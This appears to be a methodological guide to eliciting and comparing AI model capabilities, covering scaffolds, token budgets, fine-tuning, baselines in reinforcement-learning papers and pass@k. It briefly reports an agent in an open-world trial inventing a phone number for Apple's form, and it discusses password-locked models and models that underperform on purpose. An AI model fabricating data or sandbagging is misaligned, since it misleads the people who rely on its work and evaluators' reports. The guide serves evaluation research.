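Evaluators can't read thousands of long transcripts themselves, so they use language models to flag suspicious ones, then check a sample of those by hand. The practice is still new. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a guide to it, acknowledges that much of what people know comes from informal experiments and anecdote.

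### Repairs, prompts and tools

Evaluators should fix bugs before comparing two prompts, because otherwise the comparison may only show which prompt happens to avoid a bug. When a spurious failure turns up in the final run, METR lets the evaluator rerun the task, patch the fault and continue, or count the run as a success. Rerunning is safest. Counting a crashed run as a success is generous, because the run might have failed later anyway. The evaluator should also set the rule for reruns before the final run, since anyone who has seen the failures can find a reason to repeat some of them.

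Next the evaluator improves the prompt, tools and scaffold, using only the tuning tasks. Better prompts help the model understand its instructions, and AISI's checklist includes asking it to reason step by step. Tools help when the model lacks the means to do a task well, such as when it does long arithmetic in words because it can't run a program. A better scaffold helps correct mistakes, for example by having copies of the model criticise each other's work. AISI's researchers record the attempts that didn't help as well as those that did. The record saves colleagues from repeating failed attempts, and publishing it would let outsiders judge how hard the evaluator had tried.

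### A larger budget, further training and the final run

Raising the budget helps evaluators avoid counting an unfinished run as a failed one. They should make the repairs first, because a model stuck on a broken tool can use up any budget trying to get it to work.

Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that no prompt brings out, and a small amount of it usually removes refusals. But a higher score afterwards may reflect an ability that the training taught. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes formal definitions for distinguishing abilities the model already had from those it learned in fine-tuning. The distinction doesn't matter for estimating the best performance achievable within a budget, as long as the budget covers the training. A claim about the model as released requires the score from before fine-tuning.

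Finally, the evaluator freezes the best set-up and runs it on the held-out tasks. If the score is far below the tuning score, the set-up probably overfits. METR also takes a low score on easy tasks as a sign that the elicitation may have failed. It wants a written explanation of every failed run, so that a third party can check whether the evaluator wrongly counted any repairable failures as real ones.

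### How much elicitation adds

The best-known estimate dates from 2023. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted the gains from different techniques into a common unit. If a model trained with computing C reaches some score with the help of a technique, and an unaided model would need training computing C′ to match it, then

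compute-equivalent gain = C′/C.

Toolformer was a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic, although GPT-3's training used about 20 times as much compute. On those tests, the gain was therefore equivalent to at least a 20-fold increase in training compute. Most of the techniques in the survey had gains equivalent to more than a 5-fold increase, and some more than 20-fold. AISI's protocol still cites a range of 5 to 20.

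Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. Developers have since built several of the techniques into their models, including step-by-step reasoning and tool use, so an evaluator can't expect the same gains from adding them again.

Newer studies directly measure how scores change as the budget grows, counting the budget in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with budgets well beyond what evaluators usually allow. To keep long runs going, their software replaced earlier work with summaries and let the models submit answers repeatedly.

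| Benchmark | Usual budget in tokens | Extended budget | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench, hard questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

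The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. McFadyen and colleagues also counted an attempt as solved if any of its submissions was correct, and in half of the attempts they told the model whether each submission was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. The lower figure is a better guide to what people would get when they can't check an answer.

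The small gains on software depend on the starting token budget. *More compute, more capability*, AISI's summary of the same research, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks, SWE-Bench Pro and TerminalBench, by about 25 per cent. Evaluators often allow several million tokens on these benchmarks, so the usual scores already include most of the benefit. By contrast, the budget for HealthBench was small, and a far larger one still added almost nothing.

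Larger token budgets help most consistently on tasks that involve attacking computer systems. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI wrote with the security company Irregular, models failed about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks with a budget of 10 million tokens but solved them with 50 million. Success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled, so each further gain took twice as many extra tokens as the one before. The runs were still affordable, costing about $10 on average and under $60 at most.

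### Standard and commercial scaffolds

Unlike the SWE-bench Verified illustration, comparisons of scaffolds can hold the model fixed. CORE-Bench's developers compared their standard scaffold with Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent, and the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compared a plain command-line scaffold with Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on questions that need web browsing and file reading. The simplest scaffold, ReAct, is a loop in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. The scaffold that worked best for Opus 4.7 on the harder questions divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater.

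| Test | Model | Standard scaffold (%) | Alternative (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench | Claude Opus 4.5 | 42 | 78 | +36 |
| CORE-Bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 51 | about 41 | about −10 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.4 | 50.5 | 54.7 | +4.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3 | 50.7 | +12.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4 | 52.1 | +14.7 |
| GAIA, harder questions | Claude Opus 4.7 | 56 | 84 | +28 |

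The 28-point gap on GAIA probably overstates the effect of the scaffold's design. ReAct had different tools from the other two scaffolds, which shared one set and helped Opus about equally. Starace also excluded runs affected by a software fault, and counting those as wrong answers halves the gap to 14 points. All the models ran with reasoning mode off, so nobody knows whether the gap would remain with it on. GPT-5.5 gained only about 6 points from the best scaffold.

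Other comparisons found little or no gain. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared the two commercial agents with METR's own scaffolds on time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a stated chance of success. METR resampled its data many times and counted how often each commercial agent produced the longer time horizon. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's ReAct scaffold in 50.7 per cent of the samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's scaffold in 14.5 per cent. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its result.

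*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found differences of 0 to 8 points between scaffolds running the same model, most of them small enough to be due to chance. But the number of tokens used per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40. So with a tight token budget, the choice of scaffold could decide the score, even if all the scaffolds would do about equally well with unlimited tokens.

Opus 4.5 gained 36 points from the Claude Code scaffold on one test and nothing on another, so an evaluator can't assume that a gain measured on one benchmark will be the same on a different one. Trying one alternative scaffold on the tuning tasks takes little effort and will show whether the score depends on the scaffold.

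### Do newer models need less elicitation?

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models need less help from a scaffold. Starace predicted that they would before collecting any data, and this held on GAIA's easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for the small Claude Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. It didn't hold on the harder questions, where the gaps were 26, 22 and 28. The GPT-5.4 results fit the prediction, with the smallest model gaining most from Codex. All of these results compare models of different sizes, so they don't show what happens over time.

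The kind of help that most improves a model's performance has changed over successive generations. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models gained less from splitting a fixed budget into ten short attempts, and on FrontierMath the newest did slightly worse that way than in one long attempt. Yet newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, mainly by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. AISI estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the frontier time horizon on its security tasks, measured at an 80 per cent chance of success, from roughly 2 hours to 14.

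The choice of scaffold may also matter more when a company trains a model to work with its own product. CORE-Bench's developers suggest this as one explanation for the jump with Opus 4.5. Another is that their scaffold's detailed instructions, written for weaker models, had begun to hinder it. Under either explanation, a scaffold that suited an older model is a poor default for a new one. An evaluator who skips elicitation because the model is new will probably save some work on prompts but may greatly underestimate what the model can do at larger budgets.

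### Testing the methods on a hidden ability

An evaluator can't tell whether elicitation has brought out an ordinary model's full ability, because nobody knows what that full ability is. Researchers address this by training a model to hide an ability they know it has. A password-locked model, for example, gives poor answers unless the prompt contains a certain password. Its score with the password shows how well it can perform, and researchers can then test how much of that performance each elicitation method recovers without the password.

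*The Elicitation Game* (2025) compared elicitation methods on password-locked models and on a new type of model whose hidden ability is harder to elicit. The researchers made the new type with circuit-breaking, a training technique that disrupts the internal activity behind unwanted output.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Prompting | Recovered the ability on multiple-choice questions in both types of model |
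| Activation steering, which alters the model's internal activity as it runs | Failed on the multiple-choice questions |
| Fine-tuning | The only method that recovered code-writing ability in the new type |
| Combinations of methods | Tended to do better than single methods |

The researchers recommend fine-tuning whenever an evaluator has the necessary access. That is good advice for a suspicious case, but outsiders often can't fine-tune a commercial model. If they can't find an ability by prompting alone, that is weak evidence that the model lacks it, particularly for tasks like programming where the answer is long.

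In these experiments, researchers hid an ability that the model already had in full. A short course of training may restore such an ability more easily than it would bring out one that the model has only in part. A method therefore has to work on a locked model to be trusted, but it may still miss abilities in other cases. METR suggests running a password-locked model through the entire evaluation and checking that the lock doesn't lower the final score. It's unclear whether the same methods would work on a model that underperforms on purpose without having been trained to.

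### Helping an agent past obstacles

A system can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being measured. When AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack against industrial equipment, the model got stuck in the ordinary computer network it had to cross before reaching the equipment. This failure counts against its ability to carry out the whole attack alone, but shows little about how well it could attack the equipment itself.

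Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, propose letting people help in such cases. An open-world evaluation gives an agent one or a few long, realistic tasks, often on the open internet. People step in when something incidental blocks the agent, such as a CAPTCHA, and experts then study the logs. The aim is to find the most an agent can do, as early warning of capabilities that may soon be common.

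In the first trial, Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. Setup, including two dry runs, took about eight hours of human work. The agent then took 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later. The whole attempt cost about $1,000, of which $25 was spent on building and submitting the app and nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had replied.

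People intervened five times. In four cases, they either completed a step that Apple reserves for humans or fixed crashed software. In the other, the agent had lost track of login details it already had, and it found another way in after asking for help. The logs also showed that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's form. A pass mark alone would have hidden this, as well as the fact that the app's sound switch does nothing.

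One objection is that the agent may succeed only because of the help. Kapoor and colleagues concede that the agent's achievement can be hard to separate from the human's, and they ask evaluators to record when, why and how anybody stepped in. To decide which help was legitimate, evaluators can borrow METR's test for spurious failures. Anyone could have restarted the crashed software without knowing about app publishing, but explaining why Apple was likely to reject the app would have been part of the job under test. In doubtful cases, the evaluator can report how far the agent got both before and after the help.

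A single success also shows only that the agent can do the task at least sometimes. It leaves the success rate almost unknown, and the ceiling, as defined earlier, is an expected score. An agent that publishes one app in ten attempts could produce the same demonstration as one that always succeeds.

### When to stop

Evaluators can always do more elicitation, so they need a rule for when to stop. Two plots of results on the tuning tasks help, one showing score against tokens and the other showing the best score so far against days of work.

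For the first curve, McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope at the largest budget tested. If y(B) is the score at budget B, then

slope = (y(B) − y(B/2)) / log₁₀ 2,

in points per tenfold increase in budget. A model that scores 52 at 5 million tokens and 55 at 10 million has a slope of 3/0.301, or about 10. They call growth weak when the slope is below 1, which means that the last doubling added less than 0.3 points. That threshold suits their hundreds of attempts per model on most benchmarks. With one attempt at each of 60 tasks, a single extra success is 1.7 points, so the evaluator should look at two successive doublings before calling the curve flat.

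For the second curve, evaluators need to check whether gains from the latest changes could be due to chance. Suppose a new prompt solves 6 of the 60 tuning tasks that the old one failed and fails 3 that the old one solved. The gain is 5 points, but the earlier formula for paired results gives a standard error of 5 points, so the improvement may be luck. Running each task several times makes smaller gains detectable.

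A reasonable rule is to stop trying to improve the system's score when the transcripts show no more spurious failures, two doublings of the budget have added almost nothing, and several quite different changes to the set-up have brought no gain beyond chance. METR's guidelines permit stopping sooner, after the evaluator has dealt with the five most important causes of failure, even if new ones keep appearing. This limits the work, but the score may still be rising at that point, as it may be when the money runs out. If it is, the evaluator should also report how fast it was rising, so that readers know the score is a lower bound that further work could raise.

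AISI and Irregular describe another way to choose a budget, which is to find the one with the lowest cost per success. Performance usually hasn't reached its ceiling at that budget. Suppose 100 attempts cost $200 and produce 20 successes, or $10 per success. Doubling the token limit raises the total cost to $330 and the number of successes to 30, or $11 per success. The smaller budget is better value, but it understates what the model can do.

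Even when the curve is flat, a different set-up might score higher. On HealthBench, the score hardly moved as single attempts grew longer. But when McFadyen and colleagues divided the same total budget among ten separate attempts and counted the best, the share of questions on which the models reached a fixed pass mark rose from 50 to 78 per cent. A curve can also level off because the software stops the model. McFadyen and colleagues ended a run once the model gave three equivalent answers in a row, and on three of the five benchmarks at least 92 per cent of the unsolved attempts ended this way. A scaffold that pushed the model to try a new approach might have used the remaining tokens better.

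Models can complete some tasks only with a large token budget. One of AISI's simulated network attacks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who counted only completed attacks and stopped after trying 4, 8 and 16 million tokens would have seen a flat line at zero. Scoring partial progress partly guards against this. Grading errors can also flatten a curve, as with CORE-Bench's score of 78 per cent before the grading was corrected.

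### A margin for later improvements

People will keep finding better ways to use a model after the evaluation ends. If the result informs a decision about safety, the evaluator can add a margin for these later improvements. Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", in which protective measures start before a model reaches the level of capability considered dangerous. For example, if a score of 60 would be dangerous and the margin is 15 points, the measures start at 45.

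Evaluators can use experience with earlier models to set the size of the margin. For each model, they compare the first published score on a similar benchmark with the best score anyone later got from that model. On CORE-Bench the difference was 36 points for Opus 4.5, and an outsider found it in about a week. Most differences will be smaller, but a margin meant for safety should be closer to the largest difference than to the average.

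A statement about AI in general also has to allow for new models. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR projected the trend in time horizons six months ahead, using aggressive assumptions, and warned that it couldn't rule out a sudden break in the trend. In AISI's figures, for example, time horizons on security tasks had been doubling every 4.7 months at 2.5 million tokens. At that rate, they would grow by a factor of 2^(6/4.7), or about 2.4, in six months, and a 2-hour horizon would become nearly 5 hours.

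That margin would have been far too small. With 50 million tokens, the frontier horizon was already about 14 hours, so the low budget had understated capability by more than six months of progress would add. An evaluator should therefore raise the budget as far as possible first, then project from the higher score. The margin should also be wider, because the trend was about 60 per cent steeper at the larger budget. METR recommends checking any margin afterwards by asking another team to beat the original score and by comparing the projection with what agents later achieve.

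## Giving the reference system the same effort

Careless handling of the reference system, as in the earlier example of the diagnostic tool, adds to the apparent gain. Researchers neglect the reference more often than the new system, because they have spent months on the new one and know how to run it well. If the new system runs properly, then

reported gain = true gain + reference's shortfall,

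where the shortfall is the score the reference reaches when properly run minus the score it got in the comparison. Suppose an evaluator measures an older model at 45 and a new one at 62, and reports a gain of 17 points. Somebody reruns the older model with a clear prompt and enough tokens, and it scores 60. The shortfall was 15 points, so the true gain is 2.

Because of the same neglect, the older model's score understated its ability by 15 points. Anyone who took 45 as the best AI could do before the new model came out underestimated what AI could already do, and a chart of progress would show most of those 15 points arriving with the new model instead of the older one.

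The new system can have a shortfall as well, which has to be subtracted:

reported gain = true gain + reference's shortfall − new system's shortfall.

If the new model would reach 65 with the same care, the true gain is 5 points. A critic who corrects only the reference will underestimate the gain.

### Seven papers on reinforcement learning

The best-documented cases come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers, mostly to math problems. The usual reference is the same model before this training.

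In May 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven widely shared papers on such training with better-documented scores for the same models (*Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*). Some of the better-documented scores came from the official releases of Qwen, Alibaba's model family, and others from standardised tests in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025). In most of the seven papers the starting score was much too low, and in several cases the trained model did worse than the properly tested original.

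Chandak and colleagues list several likely causes, all of which can be fixed without any training. A model may give the right answer in a form that the grading program can't read. Researchers may set the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to a value the developer advises against. They may also cut answers off too early, or leave out few-shot examples, which are solved problems in the prompt that show the model what an answer should look like.

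Two of the papers show the size of the effect. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on several kinds of reward, including random ones. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) describes training a smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter version on a single problem. Both papers report scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The last column below replaces the papers' starting scores with those of Hochlehnert and colleagues, which are 64.3 for the larger model and 51.7 for the smaller.

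| Model and training | Reported start | After training | Reported gain | Gain from the standardised start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, reward for correct answers | 49.4 | 78.5 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| 7B, reward for incorrect answers | 49.4 | 73.5 | 24.1 | 9.2 |
| 7B, random reward | 49.4 | 70.8 | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| 7B, reward for answer format only | 49.4 | 63.2 | 13.8 | −1.1 |
| 1.5B, one training example | 36.0 | 73.6 | 37.6 | 21.9 |

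The corrected gains are rough, because each subtracts one team's starting score from another team's final score. A better set-up might have raised the trained models' scores too. Hochlehnert and colleagues avoided this problem by testing the original 7B model and other trained versions of it in the same way. Three of the trained versions scored between 76.5 and 79.4, or 12 to 15 points above the original's 64.3. That is close to the corrected gain for correct answers, so this kind of training does improve the model's score, by roughly half the headline figure.

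### What the criticised researchers found

Shao and colleagues took up the question of prompts in June 2025. They ran the untrained 7B model with five different ones.

| Prompt | MATH-500 score | Answers the grader could read (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4 | 78.9 |
| The label "Math Problem" | 55.8 | 72.1 |
| From the SimpleRL-Zoo project | 63.2 | 85.4 |
| From *A Sober Look* | 61.6 | 93.1 |
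| Latin filler text | 68.8 | 84.1 |

The filler was "lorem ipsum", a meaningless placeholder text. It raised the score by 19.4 points, almost as much as training on random rewards. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the Spurious Rewards team's post about these results, maintains that the findings hold across prompts. Models trained with three of the prompts did end up with similar scores, but their gains differed because the starting scores differed by up to 14 points.

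The researchers also doubt that answer format explains much, because the prompt that produced the most readable answers didn't score highest. They are probably right that format is only part of the explanation, but the starting score was still too low, which inflates the gain whatever the cause.

The main claim of *Spurious Rewards* is that the training brings out abilities the model already had. The filler text supports this, since it produced much the same improvement without training. The criticism therefore casts more doubt on the size of the reported gains than on that interpretation. The paper's ICML 2026 abstract still reports gains of 21.4 and 29.1 points.

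It is still unclear why random rewards help at all, according to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026). One possibility is that the model has memorised the benchmark. When given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6 per cent of the problems, compared with 3.8 per cent for a Llama model of similar size.

Another of the seven papers, *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025), acknowledges that some of its models gain a lot from training because they start at or near zero, since they struggle to follow instructions. It also reports strong improvements in models that already followed instructions well, and an evaluator should give those more weight.

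### When the grader misses the answer

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured the effect of answer format by grading the same stored answers with different programs. One example question asks for a runner's average speed. The original model ends with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while the trained model puts the letter B in a box, a notation common in mathematical typesetting. Both answers are right, but a program that checks only boxed text marks the original model's answer wrong.

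On 500 science questions, a program that reads only boxed answers measured a 30.6-point gain in one model's accuracy after training. Lyu's own program, which also reads answers in the text, measured a gain of 9.8 points. A third program, from Qwen's developers, measured a gain of 1.0 point. It could read some of the original model's answers that Lyu's program had missed, so even 9.8 was too high.

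Lyu compared four 7B models with their originals on multiple-choice questions outside mathematics. Differences in format accounted for 82 per cent of the gain measured by the public grading programs, and 77 per cent when language models read a sample of the answers instead. For a 32B model trained by a different method, format accounted for only about 2 per cent of the gain, because the original already boxed its answers when asked. Lyu generated new answers and did not reproduce any published evaluation, so the 82 per cent can't be used to correct other papers' results. Anyone with the stored answers can make the same check without repeating the training.

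### Seeds and settings

A seed is a number that fixes the random choices a model makes as it writes. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models with 20 seeds each and found that scores on small benchmarks varied by 5 to 15 points across seeds. AIME, an American mathematics competition often used as a benchmark, has 30 problems a year, so one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points.

Changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points, and running the same model on different computers moved them by up to 8. Scores also fell when the token limit was short or the chat template, the standard format for requests to the model, was left out. A researcher who tries several of these settings for a new model but only one for the reference can get a 10-point gain even if the new model is no better.

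The team then retested several models based on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. DeepSeek had trained this small model on worked solutions from R1, its large reasoning model, and other groups had trained it further with reinforcement learning. The scores below are averages over ten seeds.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Gain | AIME 2025 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill (reference) | 28.7 | – | 22.3 | – |
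| Open-RS3 | 29.7 | 1.0 | 24.7 | 2.4 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 6.0 | 24.0 | 1.7 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 7.6 | 27.0 | 4.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 8.3 | 30.3 | 8.0 |

Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that only DeepScaleR improved robustly over R1-Distill. FastCuRL improved modestly, mostly on the older problems, which suggests that it overfit to them.

A reader can check such results from the published spread. If two models each have n seeds, with standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the standard error of the gain is

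√((s₁² + s₂²)/n).

The standard deviation on AIME 2024 was 6.6 for DeepScaleR and 4.8 for R1-Distill, so the difference between their scores has a standard error of 2.6 and a 95 per cent interval of roughly 3 to 13 points. The interval for Open-RS3's gain runs from about −3 to 5, so it may not have improved at all. These intervals cover only chance variation in answering the same 30 problems. A gain that appears again on the next year's problems is much better evidence of improvement.

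Training on worked solutions from a stronger model gave larger and more consistent gains than most of the reinforcement learning did. OpenThinker, a model trained this way, scored 30.5 on AIME 2024 and 26.0 on AIME 2025, while the ordinary Qwen model it was compared with scored 12.3 and 7.3.

### Unequal budgets

*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a recurring fault in which researchers give the trained model more attempts than the original model. They report the trained model's pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and compare it with the original's score on one attempt or a handful.

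Giving one system more attempts than the other can produce a large measured gain even when the two are equally capable. Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of solving each problem, and its attempts are independent. With four attempts, its chance of solving a problem at least once is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 per cent. An evaluator who compared four attempts by the model with one attempt by the same model would report a gain of 46 percentage points.

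When Tu and colleagues retested published models under matched conditions, Open-RS3's score on AIME 2024 fell from the reported 46.7 to 30.9, close to the 29.7 that Hochlehnert and colleagues had found. Here the new system's reported score was too high, so the gain would have been inflated even if the reference had been measured perfectly. STILL-3's score fell by about 8 points, several others changed by less than 2 points, and a few rose. Tu and colleagues treat the differences as evidence of how sensitive scores are to test conditions, because some of the original papers had used other ways of averaging.

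Models can also differ in how many questions they answer. In a test of factual knowledge, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 questions unanswered, while a version trained to reason left only 63. On the questions both answered, their accuracy was nearly the same, at 17.4 and 17.1 per cent. The trained model could therefore get more answers right just by guessing more often. Tu and colleagues want evaluators to report the number of unanswered questions, the accuracy on questions that both models answered, and scores at several budgets, with each budget the same for both models.

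### Original models and plain prompts

Giving both systems the same prompt isn't always fair. A base model has been trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) argue in *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* that its response to a plain question may not be an attempt to answer correctly.

A textbook might print a question, then a wrong answer, then an explanation of the mistake. A base model trained on many textbooks might therefore continue a question with a wrong answer, and this could be a good prediction of what comes next on the page. Chan and colleagues compare scoring a base model on whether its answers are correct to judging a tumour classifier by how well it identifies patients' gender, a task that nobody trained it for.

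Testing a base model with plain prompts is still useful for people who plan to use it that way. But a low score on such a test is weak evidence that the model can't reason, and a higher score after training may mostly show that the model has learned to answer questions.

One remedy is to add few-shot examples, so that a correct answer becomes the likely continuation. Another is to include the developer's own instruction-trained version among the references. In the standardised tests, the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 3.3 on MATH-500, and reinforcement learning from the SimpleRL-Zoo project raised that to 12.0. The developer's instruction-trained version scored 57.5. A paper that used only the base model as its reference could report that the score had more than tripled, even though a version of the same model that scored far higher was already publicly available.

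Some trained models pass this harder test. Open Reasoner Zero, built on Qwen2.5-7B, beat the instruction-trained version of that model on five of six benchmarks, including MATH-500, where it scored 83.9 against 77.1.

### Adapting every model before the test

A more thorough remedy is to train every model briefly on the task before comparing them. Earlier researchers did this with sets of solved examples, but suitable examples are often hard to find, and which ones are chosen affects the result. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) introduces a method that needs only one solved example.

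Training starts with that example, which teaches the model the form of the task. The model then answers each benchmark question 32 times without seeing the correct answer, and training rewards the answers that match the majority. The first step can be essential. On a medical diagnosis test, a small model trained without it learned to answer "appendicitis" almost every time, because consistent answers earned the reward whether or not they were correct.

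Before adaptation, tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B led the base model by an average of 27 points. After every model was adapted, the gap almost disappeared. But the 7B version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill kept its lead, which fits the earlier finding that training on a stronger model's solutions gives more durable gains. For a 3B Llama model, the gap on MATH-500 shrank from 49.4 points to 5.8.

The gaps before adaptation are less reliable than those after it, because the earlier scores come from the original papers, which used different set-ups. The tuned Llama model scored 50.0 in its own paper and only 46.3 after adaptation, so familiarity does not explain all of the change in the gap. But the base model rose from 0.6 to 40.5, far too much for different set-ups to explain.

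Adaptation also revealed ability in specialised work. On the medical diagnosis test, the score of Google's small Gemma-3-1B rose from 21.9 to 42.3 per cent, and MedGemma 4B's rose from 69.4 to 86 per cent.

The main objection is that testing models after adaptation measures their potential instead of their performance as shipped. A hospital that buys a model and never trains it will get the performance measured before adaptation. If one developer's model works well straight away and another's doesn't, that difference matters to customers, and adaptation removes it from the comparison.

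As with fine-tuning during elicitation, the adaptation may have taught a base model the skill instead of revealing one it already had. Wang and Heckel adapted models on half of MATH-500 and found similar scores on the other half, so the models had not simply memorised answers to particular questions, though they could still have learned a general skill. Whether reinforcement learning raises the most a base model can achieve over many attempts is a separate question.

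Evaluators who want to claim that one product works better today should test the models as they are, with good prompts for each. If they want to claim that a training method adds ability, they should report scores both before and after adaptation. The extra time is modest for small models. Adapting and testing a 0.6B model took about two hours, 6.6 times as long as the 19 minutes for testing alone. This adaptation method doesn't suit programming, where the most common answer is a poor guide to the correct one, and outsiders can't apply it to models whose developers keep the weights private.

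### Checks for a reader

The quickest check is to look up the reference's score on the same version of the benchmark, in its developer's report or an independent retest. Qwen's developers reported 55.4 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the full MATH test, for instance, which isn't comparable with 64.3 on the 500-problem selection. If the paper's figure for the reference is several points below a comparable published one and nobody explains why, measuring the gain from the published figure gives a better estimate.

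The paper should also state how many attempts and tokens each system had, and whether each score is an average or the best of several tries. If the new system used more attempts or tokens, the reader also needs the reference system's score at that larger budget. Without it, the reader can't tell how much of the gain came from the new system and how much from the extra budget.

Equal tuning effort is harder to check, and it may require different settings for each system. A temperature that suits one model may harm another's performance, so Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend finding the best settings for each model separately. A fair procedure tries the same number of prompts and settings on both systems, using the same tuning tasks. If the researchers tried 40 prompts on their own system and took the reference system's prompt from an old paper, some of the gain probably comes from the extra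 prompt tuning. The grading program should also be able to read both systems' answers.

Hochlehnert and colleagues advise running each model with at least ten seeds on small benchmarks. If a paper reports only one run on a test like AIME, the gain must be well above 10 points before a reader can be confident that the new system is better.

The reference systems should include a simple method that a competent person would try first. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) cites a review of 76 papers that claimed machine learning could solve certain equations of physics and engineering faster than standard numerical methods. In 60 of them, the researchers had understated how well the standard methods perform. For a language model, the simple method might be to put a few solved examples in the prompt.

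A random reward can serve the same purpose for a new training method. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, the model trained on correct answers finished 7.7 points above the one trained on random rewards. Both models took the same test after training, so the dispute over the starting score doesn't affect that difference.

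## Estimating a ceiling from repeated runs

Language model output is partly random, so a model can fail a task on one run and solve it on the next. One run per task therefore understates what the model can do when a user can make several attempts. Evaluators who run many set-ups and report the highest score usually overstate what the model can do, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be one that chance has raised.

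### Pass@k

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, measures what repeated attempts add. An evaluator could make exactly k attempts at each task and count the tasks solved at least once, but the result would depend heavily on luck. Making more attempts than k gives a steadier estimate. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, use a formula that OpenAI researchers introduced in 2021 for testing programs. If c of n attempts succeed, then for any k up to n

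pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, not a capability ceiling. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures.

Suppose a model succeeds once in 10 attempts. There are 252 ways to choose five of the 10, and 126 of them leave out the success. The estimate of pass@5, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds, is therefore 50 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single attempt. Treating 10 per cent as the true rate and calculating 1 − 0.9⁵ gives 41 per cent. That method's estimates are too low on average, while the counting formula is unbiased.

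Evaluators have to apply the formula to each task separately and then average the results. A model with an even chance of solving each task has an average success rate of 50 per cent and a pass@10 of 99.9 per cent. A model that always solves half the tasks and never solves the others has the same average success rate, but its pass@10 is 50 per cent.

When no attempt succeeds, the formula gives zero, but the true rate may be higher. After 256 failures, the success rate could still be as high as 1.2 per cent per attempt, at 95 per cent confidence. A model with that rate would almost certainly solve the task within 1,024 attempts. "Unsolvable" in this kind of research therefore always means unsolved in some number of attempts.

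### When several attempts count as capability

The grader can identify the correct attempt, but users benefit only if they can identify it too. A programmer with good tests can do this, as can a mathematician with a proof checker or an attacker who sees whether a break-in worked. For these users, pass@k is close to the expected score of a real set-up that runs the model k times and keeps the attempt that passes the check. That set-up counts towards the ceiling as long as the budget covers all the attempts and the checking.

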